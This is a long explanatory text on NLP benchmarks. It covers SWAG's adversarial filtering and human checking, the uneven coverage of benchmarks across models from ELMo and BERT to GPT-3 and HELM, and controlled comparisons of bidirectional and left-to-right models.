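The formal target is the average error that a family of classifiers f makes on a dataset D of N examples when each example in turn is held out:

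I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f trained on D without example i, example i).

Here L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answers get worse. A large I means that training on the rest of the dataset doesn't help with the example left out. Finding the endings that maximize I is impractical, because changing one context's endings affects the classifier for every other context, so the rounds of replacement only approximate them.

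Potts illustrates a round with the context "The mixture creams the butter. Sugar", whose real ending is "is added". The table adds three invented endings and invented scores to this example, and uses three wrong endings at a time instead of nine.

| Ending | Before the round | Score | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| is added | Real ending | 2.0 | Real ending |
| is sprinkled on top | In use | 2.6 | In use |
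| is in many foods | In use | 0.4 | Removed |
| is the the bowl | In use | −1.0 | Removed |
| is poured into a shoe | In reserve | 2.3 | In use, for "is in many foods" |
| walks to the counter | In reserve | 1.1 | In use, for "is the the bowl" |

Before the round, one of the three wrong endings scored higher than the real one, and afterwards two do. "Walks to the counter" still scores below the real ending, "is added", because a replacement only has to outscore the ending it replaces. A later round may remove it. The repeated "the" that gave away one ending is gone. If the same happens in other contexts, the next classifier will have to use a clue other than repeated words.

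### The four style classifiers

The classifier in SWAG's filter combined four small networks, each suited to a different kind of clue:

- One received the lengths of the context and the ending, together with perplexity figures from the language model. These included the perplexity of the ending by itself and of the ending given the context.
- One averaged the vectors of the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order.
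- One looked for telltale runs of two to five words in the second sentence.
- One read the second sentence in both directions, but with only its 100 commonest words left in place. A grammatical tag, such as "noun", stood in for every other word, so the network had access to sentence structure and little of the content.

Another small network combined the four models' outputs into one score. To save computation, the early rounds used only the network that took the lengths and perplexity figures. Selecting wrong answers against that network alone did not lower the accuracy of the four models together. Once the other three were added to the selection, accuracy fell from around 60% to close to chance.

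### The human check

In the toy example, the classifier mistook "is sprinkled on top" for the real ending because it is a sensible thing to happen to sugar next, so the filter kept it. A filter that keeps the most convincing endings will also keep some that are right. Zellers and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look at each question.

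A worker read the context with six endings, the real one and five of the nine that had survived filtering. The worker picked the best and second-best endings and rated each of the six as likely, unlikely or gibberish. The instructions gave "rides a horse using a hose" as an example of an unlikely ending.

| Workers' judgment | Generated endings | Real endings |
|---|---|---|
| Picked as best | 9.3% | 53.5% |
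| Picked as second best | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| Not picked | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| Rated likely | 33.3% | 80.3% |
| Rated unlikely | 57.5% | 19.0% |
| Rated gibberish | 9.1% | 0.7% |

A question entered the dataset only if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. The researchers removed gibberish and any generated ending the worker had ranked first or second. If too few usable endings remained, they sent the question back to workers with new candidates. If more than three wrong endings remained, as happened for 62% of questions, they set aside the one that looked most likely.

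The check was less strict about plausible endings. Workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely, and such an ending could stay as a wrong answer if the worker preferred others. The right answer to a SWAG question is therefore the best of the four endings, and the wrong ones can also be plausible.

When workers ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the group added an extra training question with the generated ending as its right answer. SWAG has 25,618 such questions, about 35% of its training set. The development and test sets have none, so every right answer there is a real caption and every wrong one came from the language model.

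Several workers judged the same endings for about the first 1,000 questions. Pairs of workers agreed 72% of the time on which endings were best, second best or neither, and 64% of the time on whether endings were likely, unlikely or gibberish. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the ranking and 0.39 for the ratings. Zellers and colleagues considered this high enough to use one worker for each of the remaining 112,000 questions. To maintain quality, they gave workers a qualifying test, paid bonuses for accuracy, and dropped anyone who placed the real ending in the top two less than 55% of the time. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

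### The 2018 baselines and the human scores

Zellers and colleagues ran many systems on SWAG, including some given only part of each question. These partial-input baselines show how much a system can achieve without the rest. The table gives test accuracy for systems trained only on questions whose right answers are real captions.

| System | Ending only | Second sentence only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
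| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| fastText | 26.9 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | 31.8 | 32.4 | 43.6 |
| LSTM with ELMo vectors | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| ESIM with GloVe vectors | Not run | 35.1 | 52.7 |
| ESIM with ELMo vectors | Not run | 45.7 | 59.2 |

The filter worked well against models similar to those it used. FastText, which did well on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, barely beat guessing on SWAG. Always choosing the shortest ending scored 27.0%, so the human check had not reintroduced length as a clue. A program that looked up cause-and-effect links in ConceptNet, a hand-built database of everyday facts, scored 26.0%. Only 30.4% of the questions had an answer with any such link.

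Without the first sentence, systems using ELMo did much better than these. Replacing GloVe with ELMo raised the accuracy of the ending-only LSTM from 31.8% to 42.9%. The best system, ESIM with ELMo, beat guessing by 34.2 points with both sentences and by 20.7 points with only the second, so it kept about three-fifths of its advantage without the first sentence. Some of that may be legitimate knowledge, since a few endings are absurd in any context, but much less than the full 59.2% accuracy can be credited to reasoning from one event to the next.

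To find out what the best system lacked, the researchers sampled 100 development questions that it got wrong and asked five workers to choose between its answer and the right one. The workers preferred the right answer 94% of the time. Their most common reason, at 53.7%, was that the right answer suited the situation better. The system's answer was badly formed in 18.1% of cases and implausible in any context in 14.4%, and in 12.0% both endings seemed equally likely. In one question, an old man rides a small bumper car. The system gave a probability of 77% to the ending in which several people "get in the parking lot" and 7% to the right ending, in which they get stuck with other bumper cars. The only fact about bumper cars in the knowledge base ConceptNet was that they are vehicles.

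The human scores come from 100 questions. One Mechanical Turk worker got 82.8% right, three voting together got 85.1%, and five got 88.0%. The "expert", the paper's first author, got 85.0%. With only 100 questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 93%, so the human figure is rough. BERT scored 86.3% two months later, which is within that range. The human check also raised the human scores somewhat, because it had already discarded the questions on which a worker preferred several generated endings to the real caption.

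### What the filter could not catch

Adversarial filtering makes a dataset hard for a particular family of classifiers. The f in the formula for I(D, f) stands for the four style networks, and their high error does not limit how accurate a stronger model can be. When SWAG was released, the networks inside the filter were close to chance, but a system with ELMo's pretrained vectors picked the right ending 43% of the time from the endings alone.

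Three of the four networks had no access to the first sentence, and the other had only lengths and perplexity figures from it, so the filter could do little about artefacts in how an ending relates to its context. Zellers and colleagues also deliberately restricted the filter to style, and chose to leave in clues such as unlikely events, like riding a horse using a hose. These clues work without the context, and on a broad definition they are artefacts too. Keeping them is defensible, because knowing that nobody rides a horse with a hose is part of common sense, but it means that some questions don't test inference from one event to the next.

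Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, looked through the data and found that the generated endings still contained repeated words and other traces of the model that produced them. They treat the difference in authorship as a confound, an alternative explanation for a high score. The confound is serious because a perfect detector of machine-written text would answer every question in the test set correctly without any common sense.

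Zellers and colleagues (2018) warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", and suggested that ELMo was already picking up some of them. Because systems scored far below people, they thought a system would need more than artefacts to solve SWAG. They also proposed running the filter again as language models improved. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hella Swag*, with BERT as the classifier, after finding that BERT could answer most SWAG questions from the endings alone.

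## Why are differently pretrained models often not tested on the same tasks?

Developers mostly pick tests that suit their model's design, and they can't run benchmarks that don't exist yet, so the papers on two models may have few scores in common. For example, Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on five benchmarks, but their paper includes GPT scores for only two of them, GLUE and SWAG.

| Benchmark | What the system must return | ELMo | GPT | BERT-Large |
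|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, by the BERT paper's averaging rule | A label or a number | 71.0, in a BiLSTM with attention | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| SWAG, test accuracy | One of four endings | 59.2, in ESIM | 78.0 | 86.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1, development F1 | A stretch of words from a paragraph | 85.6, in BiDAF | None listed | 90.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, test F1 | A stretch of words, or "no answer" | None listed | None listed | 83.1 |
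| CoNLL-2003, test F1 | A label for every word | 92.2, in a tagging network | None listed | 92.8 |

SQuAD is the question-answering dataset behind GLUE's QNLI task, and version 2.0 adds questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer. SQuAD's F1 score measures how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. CoNLL-2003 tests named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

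ELMo has scores on four of the five benchmarks, but each comes from a different system that uses ELMo as a component. One of these is BiDAF, a question-answering network that takes ELMo's vectors as input. The scores in the BERT column all come from one network, with a small new layer added for each task.

### What seven papers reported

Coverage is just as patchy across the papers on seven well-known models: ELMo, GPT, BERT, ULMFiT, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3. ULMFiT is a method for fine-tuning a pretrained LSTM (Howard and Ruder, 2018). GPT-2 is OpenAI's larger successor to GPT, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tests it without any fine-tuning. Google's T5 has both an encoder and a decoder, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) fine-tunes it on every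 task. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-Large. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tests it with a few examples in its prompt and no further training, which is known as few-shot evaluation.

| Model | Use on each task | Tasks in its paper | All of GLUE | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT (2018) | Fine-tuned | Text classification | No | No |
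| ELMo (2018) | Frozen, as input to other systems | SQuAD, SNLI, sentiment, named entities, who did what to whom, which phrases refer to the same thing | No | No |
| GPT (2018) | Fine-tuned | GLUE, SNLI, SciTail (science NLI), RACE (school exams), Story Cloze (story endings) | Yes | No |
| BERT (2018) | Fine-tuned | GLUE, SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, SWAG, named entities | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 (2019) | No training on the task | Predicting text, Winograd schemas, conversational and factual questions, summarisation, translation | No | No |
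| T5 (2019) | Fine-tuned | GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, summarisation, translation | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Prompted | More than two dozen datasets, including SuperGLUE, HellaSwag (SWAG's successor), factual questions and translation | No | No |

Only three of the seven papers report a GLUE score, and only BERT's reports one for SWAG. The papers on GPT and GPT-2 came from the same company eight months apart and have no benchmark in common. Model size didn't prevent a comparison, because GPT-2 came in four sizes, the smallest equivalent to GPT and the next to BERT-Large. Radford and colleagues planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on GLUE later. They didn't know whether its extra data and size would make up for the weakness of reading in only one direction, which BERT's results had shown.

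### Tasks that suit the model's output

An encoder-only model such as BERT returns one prediction for each token or one for the whole text. These predictions are enough to label a sentence or mark an answer in a paragraph, but not to write a translation or a summary. Raffel and colleagues wanted all their models to do every task, including translation, so they left encoder-only models out of their comparisons. They tested a masked-word objective similar to BERT's, but not BERT's architecture.

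GPT-2 had the opposite advantage, since a decoder can attempt any task that requires writing text. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) after a news article and let the model continue. A BERT-style encoder could not have been scored this way because it isn't built to generate text. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, barely above the 21.0 average for three sentences picked at random from the article.

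Tasks that need a label for each word are harder for a decoder. In the invented sentences "Jordan scored thirty points" and "Jordan borders Iraq", the words that show what kind of name "Jordan" is come after it. A decoder's representation of "Jordan" includes only the context before the name, and here there is none. The same problem arises on SQuAD, where a left-to-right version of BERT scored about ten points lower than a bidirectional one.

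GPT's question-answering tests were RACE and Story Cloze, both multiple choice, so the model only had to score each option. Radford and colleagues justified RACE by saying that it has more questions that need reasoning than SQuAD does. That may well be true, but RACE's multiple-choice format also suited their model.

### Three ways for a decoder to answer a classification question

GLUE tasks require labels, but a decoder produces next-word probabilities. Researchers can get labels from a decoder by adding a classification layer, comparing the probabilities of the labels, or having the model write out its answer.

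**Added layer.** Radford and colleagues added a layer to GPT and fine-tuned the whole network. The model reads the text, and the new layer turns the last token's vector h into label probabilities:

P(label | text) = softmax(hW),

where W is a new table of weights and softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. GPT's vectors have 768 numbers, so a two-label task such as SST-2 needs only 1,536 new weights. At this point the model is no longer predicting words, and its test looks almost the same as BERT's.

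**Label likelihood** needs no new weights and no further training. To classify film reviews, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end of each review and compared the probabilities that GPT gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For an invented review such as "The plot goes nowhere", the model is right if it gives "negative" the higher probability.

Options of several words need a further rule. The probability of a phrase is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer phrases tend to lose. Brown and colleagues therefore usually compared the average per token,

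score = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | context, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

for an option with n tokens w₁ to wₙ. The table applies both rules to two possible endings for SWAG's sentence about the woman at the piano, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Ending | Word probabilities | Product | Average per word (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks away | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| sets her fingers on the keys | 0.4 for each of six words | 0.004 | 0.40 |

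With the same model, the product favours "looks away" and the average favours the right ending. For three datasets, including RACE, Brown and colleagues used another rule and divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt such as "Answer:". This corrects for answers that are probable after any prompt. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.10 after the question and 0.05 after the generic prompt, while "mercury" has 0.04 and 0.002. The ratios are 2 and 20, so "mercury" scores higher. Brown and colleagues chose this rule because it raised GPT-3's scores on the development sets, so they tuned the scoring rule too.

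In generation, the model writes its answer and a program compares the text with the right label. This method also works for translation and open questions, but the model can write something that isn't one of the labels. Raffel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model answering "hamburger" to an NLI question. They counted any such output as wrong, though none of their trained models produced one.

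### How T5 turned every task into text

Raffel and colleagues trained their model to write the answer to every task as text. Each input begins with a short prefix that identifies the task. They used the same training objective for every task, so a new task needed no new layer.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |
| MNLI | The task's prefix, the premise "I hate pigeons." and a hypothesis about feeling animosity towards them | entailment |
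| STS-B | The task's prefix and two sentences | A number written as text, such as 2.6 |
| WNLI | A passage with the ambiguous pronoun between asterisks | The noun that the pronoun refers to |

T5 produces text for every task, which changed two of GLUE's tasks. STS-B asks for a similarity score, so the researchers rounded the human ratings to the nearest 0.2 and wrote them as text. A rating of 2.57 became "2.6", and the model chose among 21 strings instead of predicting a number. For WNLI, the model names the noun a pronoun refers to instead of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers never trained on WNLI itself, because its examples overlap with those of another Winograd dataset in SuperGLUE, so they used that dataset and a further set of pronoun examples. T5 and BERT therefore both have WNLI scores, but they learned from different examples and answered differently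 worded questions.

Raffel and colleagues changed one factor at a time, such as the pretraining objective, and measured its effect on classification, question answering, summarisation and translation. Without pretraining, their baseline model's GLUE average fell from 83.3 to 66.2, but its score for translating English into French barely changed, which testing on GLUE alone would not have shown. They attribute the small change to the large amount of training data for that language pair.

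Uniformity did not make T5 directly comparable with earlier models. Its baseline had about 220 million parameters, twice as many as BERT-Base, and was pretrained on about 34 billion tokens, against BERT's 137 billion. Raffel and colleagues therefore say the two cannot be compared directly, although their MNLI scores were close.

### Frozen features, fine-tuning and prompting

Models also differ in how much they learn from a task's labelled examples. ELMo's weights stay frozen while a separate network learns the task, whereas fine-tuning trains the whole model. GPT-3's weights also stay frozen, but there is no separate network to train, and the model uses only the labelled examples in its prompt.

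Devlin and colleagues measured part of this difference by using BERT-Base in both of the older ways on named-entity recognition. Fine-tuning gave an F1 of 96.4 on the development set. Freezing BERT and feeding its vectors to a new BiLSTM gave 96.1 with the top four layers joined, 94.9 with only the last layer, and 91.0 with only the input vectors. So frozen features can come close to fine-tuning, but only with a good choice of layers. This is one task, and a frozen model may do worse on tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

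Few-shot prompting is a much bigger change. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks that followed GLUE. GPT-3 was given 32 labelled examples per task in its prompt, while BERT-Large was fine-tuned on the full training sets.

| System | SuperGLUE score | COPA | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 69.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | 71.8 | 92.0 | 49.4 |
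| Best fine-tuned system at the time | 89.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

GPT-3's average score was 2.8 points higher than BERT-Large's, but the gap varied widely by task, and GPT-3 won on only four of the eight. It led by 21 points on COPA, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. It trailed by 20 points on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and did no better there than guessing between the two labels.

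The comparison shows that a very large decoder could match an older fine-tuned encoder with far fewer labelled examples. It can't show whether decoders are better than encoders, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and access to labels. Brown and colleagues could have fine-tuned GPT-3, but they left that to future work. Later work showed that encoders can be prompted too. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), the encoder DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE with GPT-3's prompts and one example, against 68.9 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning DeBERTa raised its score by more than 20 points, so the choice between prompting and fine-tuning mattered far more here than the type of model.

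### Dates, hidden labels, cost and copied scores

ELMo came out two months before GLUE and six months before SWAG, so the ELMo paper could not include scores on either. Those scores come from the benchmarks' creators. The GPT paper appeared two months before SWAG, so GPT's 78.0 on SWAG comes from a later run. Such missing scores are filled in only if someone tests the older model on the newer benchmark, and researchers have little reason to do so once a stronger model exists.

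GLUE's test labels are hidden and its test server limits submissions, so many experiments use the development set instead. Raffel and colleagues do this in all their comparisons of training methods, and they leave WNLI out of the GLUE average because its development set is adversarial. Their baseline's average of 83.3 therefore can't be compared directly with BERT-Large's leaderboard score of 80.5, which includes WNLI. Without WNLI, BERT-Large averages 82.1 in the BERT paper. Raffel and colleagues also used the development set to choose which saved version of the baseline to report, which can raise its score. On MNLI's matched development set, the baseline scored 84.2 and BERT-Large 86.6.

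GPT-3 was often too large to run on the test servers, so Brown and colleagues submitted few-shot results only for SuperGLUE and two other datasets. For other datasets with private test answers, they reported development scores.

Cost also limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment. Raffel and colleagues wanted to run every experiment several times to measure random variation, but found this too expensive. They repeated only the baseline, training it ten times, and assumed that the other versions varied by similar amounts.

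Copying another model's published score takes much less work than testing that model again, but the copied score and the new model's score may have been measured differently. On STS-B, GPT scores 82.0 in its own paper, which used the Pearson correlation, and 80.0 in the BERT paper, which used the Spearman correlation. BERT-Large's Spearman score is 86.5, so comparing it with the figure from the GPT paper would give a gap of 4.5 points instead of 6.5.

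The scores that GPT-2 was compared with came from five other papers. One was for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63.2%, and the previous best system got 59.2%. The older system could choose only words that had already appeared in the passage. Radford and colleagues found that this restriction would have hurt GPT-2, because 19% of the answers don't appear earlier in the passage. They had also raised GPT-2's score from 52.7% to 63.2% by blocking very common words such as "the" as answers. Part of the four-point lead therefore comes from the rules for choosing a word.

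Sometimes researchers cannot reproduce the conditions under which a rival model was tested. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) tested a few-shot method for smaller models on SuperGLUE, but could not use the same examples as GPT-3. On most tasks GPT-3 had received different examples for every question, and the examples for the other tasks were not available on request. The paper instead used 32 new examples per task, drawn at random, and its method also used up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task. It argues that the exact choice of examples makes little difference to GPT-3.

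### Coverage before and after HELM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) measured how unevenly language models had been tested and tried to fix the problem. They found 405 datasets in the papers on more than 40 models. T5 and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters had no datasets in common in their original papers, and several other models had no public results.

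HELM has 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language. Before the project, the average model had results on 17.9% of them. Even this overstates how many comparable results existed, since Liang and colleagues counted results from any later paper and under any conditions. For example, T5's published accuracy on HellaSwag came from fine-tuning and GPT-3's from prompting.

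The group then ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same scenarios, with the same prompts and five examples in each, and raised coverage to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models caused the remaining gaps. The work took 4,939 runs, about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. Few groups proposing a new model would spend that much money and computing time testing other groups' models.

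Giving every model the same prompts can still favor some of them. In HELM, Liang and colleagues warn that some models may do better with other prompts or methods, and they found that changing the prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. T5's designers built it for fine-tuning, before few-shot prompting became popular, so HELM tests it in a way they hadn't planned for. HELM also leaves out BERT, because it defines a language model as something that takes in text and produces text.

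Benchmark coverage was still patchy in 2026. In May of that year, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible model-benchmark pairs (7.6%) had a score. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs. No more than six models had scores on the same 13 benchmarks.

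These percentages can't show that coverage has worsened since HELM's 17.9%, because Liang and colleagues measured coverage of 16 scenarios they had chosen, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with every benchmark they could find, including obscure ones. The figure of six models is more informative because it comes from well-covered models and benchmarks.

Developers' choices partly explain why models are often not tested on the same tasks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that leading developers have no common set of benchmarks and tend to publish scores on those that show their own model's strengths. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions. Public information doesn't show whether their developers never ran the test or ran it and kept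 the result private, so a missing score may mean that a model did badly.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that many of the missing scores are predictable, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Their method predicts a hidden score from a model's known scores with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but the gap between two close competitors is often smaller. Even published scores may not be comparable, because differences in testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

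## When two architectures take the same test, what does the gap between them show?

A gap between two published scores reflects every difference between the two systems. BERT-Large beat GPT by 7.7 points on GLUE (80.5 against 72.8) and by 8.3 points on SWAG (86.3% against 78.0%). BERT reads text in both directions and GPT reads left to right, but they also differed in several other ways, so these gaps don't show how much reading direction matters. In experiments that change fewer things at once, reading direction has a smaller effect on most tasks, and on some tasks the left-to-right model scores higher.

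### What else differed between BERT and GPT

Devlin and colleagues made BERT similar to GPT so that the two methods would be easier to compare, and they list the remaining differences.

| | GPT | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction | Left to right | Both directions |
| Parameters | About 110 million | 340 million |
| Pretraining text | 800 million words of books | The same books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia |
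| Words per training step | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Pretraining tasks | Next word | Masked words and next-sentence prediction |
| Markers that separate sentences and collect the answer | First used in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | The same for every task | Chosen for each task on the development set |

BERT and GPT were both trained for a million steps, but BERT processed four times as many words because its batches were four times as large. On the small datasets, Devlin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-Large several times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the development set.

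BERT-Base has 12 layers and about as many parameters as GPT, so comparing the two removes the difference in size. By the BERT paper's averaging rule, which leaves out WNLI, GPT scores 75.1 on GLUE, BERT-Base 79.6 and BERT-Large 82.1. So 2.5 of the 7.0 points between GPT and BERT-Large came from making BERT bigger. The other 4.5 points are spread unevenly over the tasks. BERT-Base leads GPT by 10.4 points on RTE but by only 0.9 on QQP.

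Size mattered more on SWAG. Devlin and colleagues report only a development score for BERT-Base, 81.6%. BERT-Large scored almost the same on the development and test sets (86.6% and 86.3%), so BERT-Base's lead over GPT was probably between three and four points, less than half of BERT-Large's 8.3-point lead.

The length of pretraining may explain some of the remaining gap. BERT-Base gained almost one point on MNLI between its 500,000th and its millionth step. GPT, which used a quarter as many words in each step, may have lost a similar amount by training on less text.

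### The BERT paper's controlled test

Devlin and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that retrains a system without one of its parts to measure what that part contributed. They pretrained two variants of BERT-Base with the same size, data, input format and fine-tuning method. One dropped next-sentence prediction but still learned to predict masked words. The other also dropped next-sentence prediction, but it learned to predict the next word instead of masked words, and it read only from left to right in both pretraining and fine-tuning. All the scores come from development sets.

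| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| No next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right, no next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

BERT-Base beats the left-to-right version by 9.2 points on MRPC, 2.3 on MNLI and 0.6 on SST-2. The middle row separates the effect of next-sentence prediction from that of the training objective and reading direction. On QNLI, next-sentence prediction accounts for 3.5 of the 4.1 points, so a reader who compared only the top and bottom rows would give reading direction too much credit. On MRPC, the change of objective and direction accounts for 9.0 of the 9.2 points.

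BERT's left-to-right version scored 82.1 on MNLI, equal to GPT's test score on the same kinds of text. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but the match suggests that BERT's extra data and different input format added little on this task. BERT-Large leads GPT by 4.6 points on the MNLI test. BERT-Base already led by 2.5 points, and the larger model added the other 2.1. Devlin and colleagues conclude that BERT's two pretraining tasks, and the two-way reading they allow, account for most of its improvement over GPT. That conclusion is fair for models of equal size, but size explains nearly half of BERT-Large's lead on MNLI.

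### Why the effect depends on the task

A left-to-right model has processed its whole input by the last token, and GPT's classification layer uses that token's vector. Its disadvantage is that it computes each earlier word's representation without access to the words that follow.

On SST-2 this lowers accuracy only slightly, because a single word such as "dreadful" is often enough to show that a review is negative. The half-point difference is about four of the 872 development sentences. On MNLI the premise comes first, so the model can compare each word of the hypothesis with the whole premise.

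SQuAD is much harder for a left-to-right model, which must judge whether each word starts or ends the answer without the words after it. Devlin and colleagues tested this by adding a small two-way network (a BiLSTM) on top of the left-to-right model. SQuAD's F1 rose from 77.8 to 84.9, recovering about 70% of the loss, so missing context at the output caused much of that loss. The same addition lowered MRPC from 77.5 to 75.7, so the MRPC loss must have another cause.

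One possible explanation is that paraphrase depends on details missing from the second sentence. Suppose the first sentence is "The firm closed its Ohio plant on Friday" and the second is "The firm closed its plant". Every word of the second sentence has a match in the first, and a left-to-right model has to notice at the end that "Ohio" and "Friday" have no match. Devlin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. MRPC's development set has only 408 pairs, so the nine-point drop is about 37 pairs.

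### A ranking that reverses

HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, contains the same kind of question about video captions and how-to articles from WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT and both sizes of BERT on it.

| Test | GPT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 78.0 | 81.6 (development set) | 86.3 |
| HellaSwag, all questions | 41.7 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag, video captions | 43.8 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
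| HellaSwag, WikiHow | 40.5 | 37.7 | 45.0 |

BERT-Base beats GPT on SWAG and trails it on HellaSwag, though the two have the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters. BERT-Base still leads on HellaSwag's video captions, which come from one of SWAG's two sources. GPT leads overall because it does better on WikiHow, which supplies about 65% of the test questions. If video captions made up more than about 60% of the test, BERT-Base would lead overall with the same accuracy on each source.

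Zellers and colleagues suggest that left-to-right reading may suit WikiHow, and that reasoning in both directions over long passages may be too hard for a 12-layer model. BERT-Large, which has 24 layers, beat GPT on both kinds of text. This fits their suggestion but doesn't confirm it, because BERT-Large is also wider and has three times as many parameters.

GPT generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and BERT-Large filtered them. BERT-Base is likely to misjudge the same endings as BERT-Large, since both learned from the same text in the same way, so the filter probably lowered BERT-Base's score. But GPT may rate its own sentences as unusually plausible, which would lower GPT's score. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so a lead of 1.2 points can't show that decoders are better at predicting events. The scores are also out of date, since in 2025 a decoder with a billion parameters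 got 62.9% on HellaSwag without any fine-tuning on it.

### Changing the reading direction of a trained model

The left-to-right version of BERT changed both the pretraining objective and the attention (which words each word's representation can draw on). Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, varied only the attention. They started from the same pretrained weights of Gemma 2, a downloadable decoder from Google, and fine-tuned the model on GLUE with either its usual left-to-right attention or attention in both directions. They call the adapted model Gemma Encoder.

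The researchers also varied how the model turns its token vectors into the single vector the classification layer needs. The table gives average GLUE scores on the development sets, excluding WNLI.

| Attention in fine-tuning | Source of the final vector | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Best method for each size | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| Left to right | Last token | 88.6 | 90.4 |
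| Left to right | Learned weighting of all tokens | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| Left to right | Plain average of all tokens | 84.5 | 87.5 |

For the smaller model, the version that reads in both directions scores 0.8 points higher than the left-to-right version if the latter uses its last token, and 4.9 points higher if it averages all its tokens. Averaging works poorly for the left-to-right version because its early tokens' vectors contain nothing about the rest of the text. RTE, with 277 development examples, accounts for 2.9 of the 4.9 points. A researcher would conclude that reading direction matters a great deal after averaging the tokens in both versions, but hardly at all after using the last token.

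Devlin and colleagues found that removing the left-to-right restriction during fine-tuning made their model worse, because fine-tuning then no longer matched pretraining. Gemma improved when Suganthan and colleagues made the same change. Gemma 2 is much larger than BERT-Base, which may be why it adapts more easily, though neither group tested that.

Suganthan and colleagues also compared Gemma Encoder with T5 on GLUE. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 90.9, and a T5 with 6.5 billion parameters scored 90.5. The smaller Gemma scored 89.2 in this comparison, and a T5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.1. These gaps are small, and the models differ in size and pretraining data as well as design.

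The Gemma Encoder paper leaves out one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, ReCoRD, as incompatible with an encoder-only model, so its SuperGLUE average of 90.8 covers seven tasks. ReCoRD asks a system to fill a blank in a statement about a news article with a name from the article. Gemma Encoder reduces each text to a single vector and then predicts a label or a score, which doesn't fit a task whose possible answers change with every article. But an encoder can do ReCoRD by marking the answer in the text, as it does on SQuAD, and another 2025 study tested encoders on ReCoRD that way. The omission therefore reflects how Gemma Encoder produces its answers.

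### Changing only the pretraining objective

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters. In the main runs, models of identical design learned to predict either masked words or next words from the same 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order. During fine-tuning, every model used context from both directions, however it had been pretrained. The researchers tried six learning rates for each model on each of 12 datasets and repeated every run with five random seeds, for about 15,000 runs in all.

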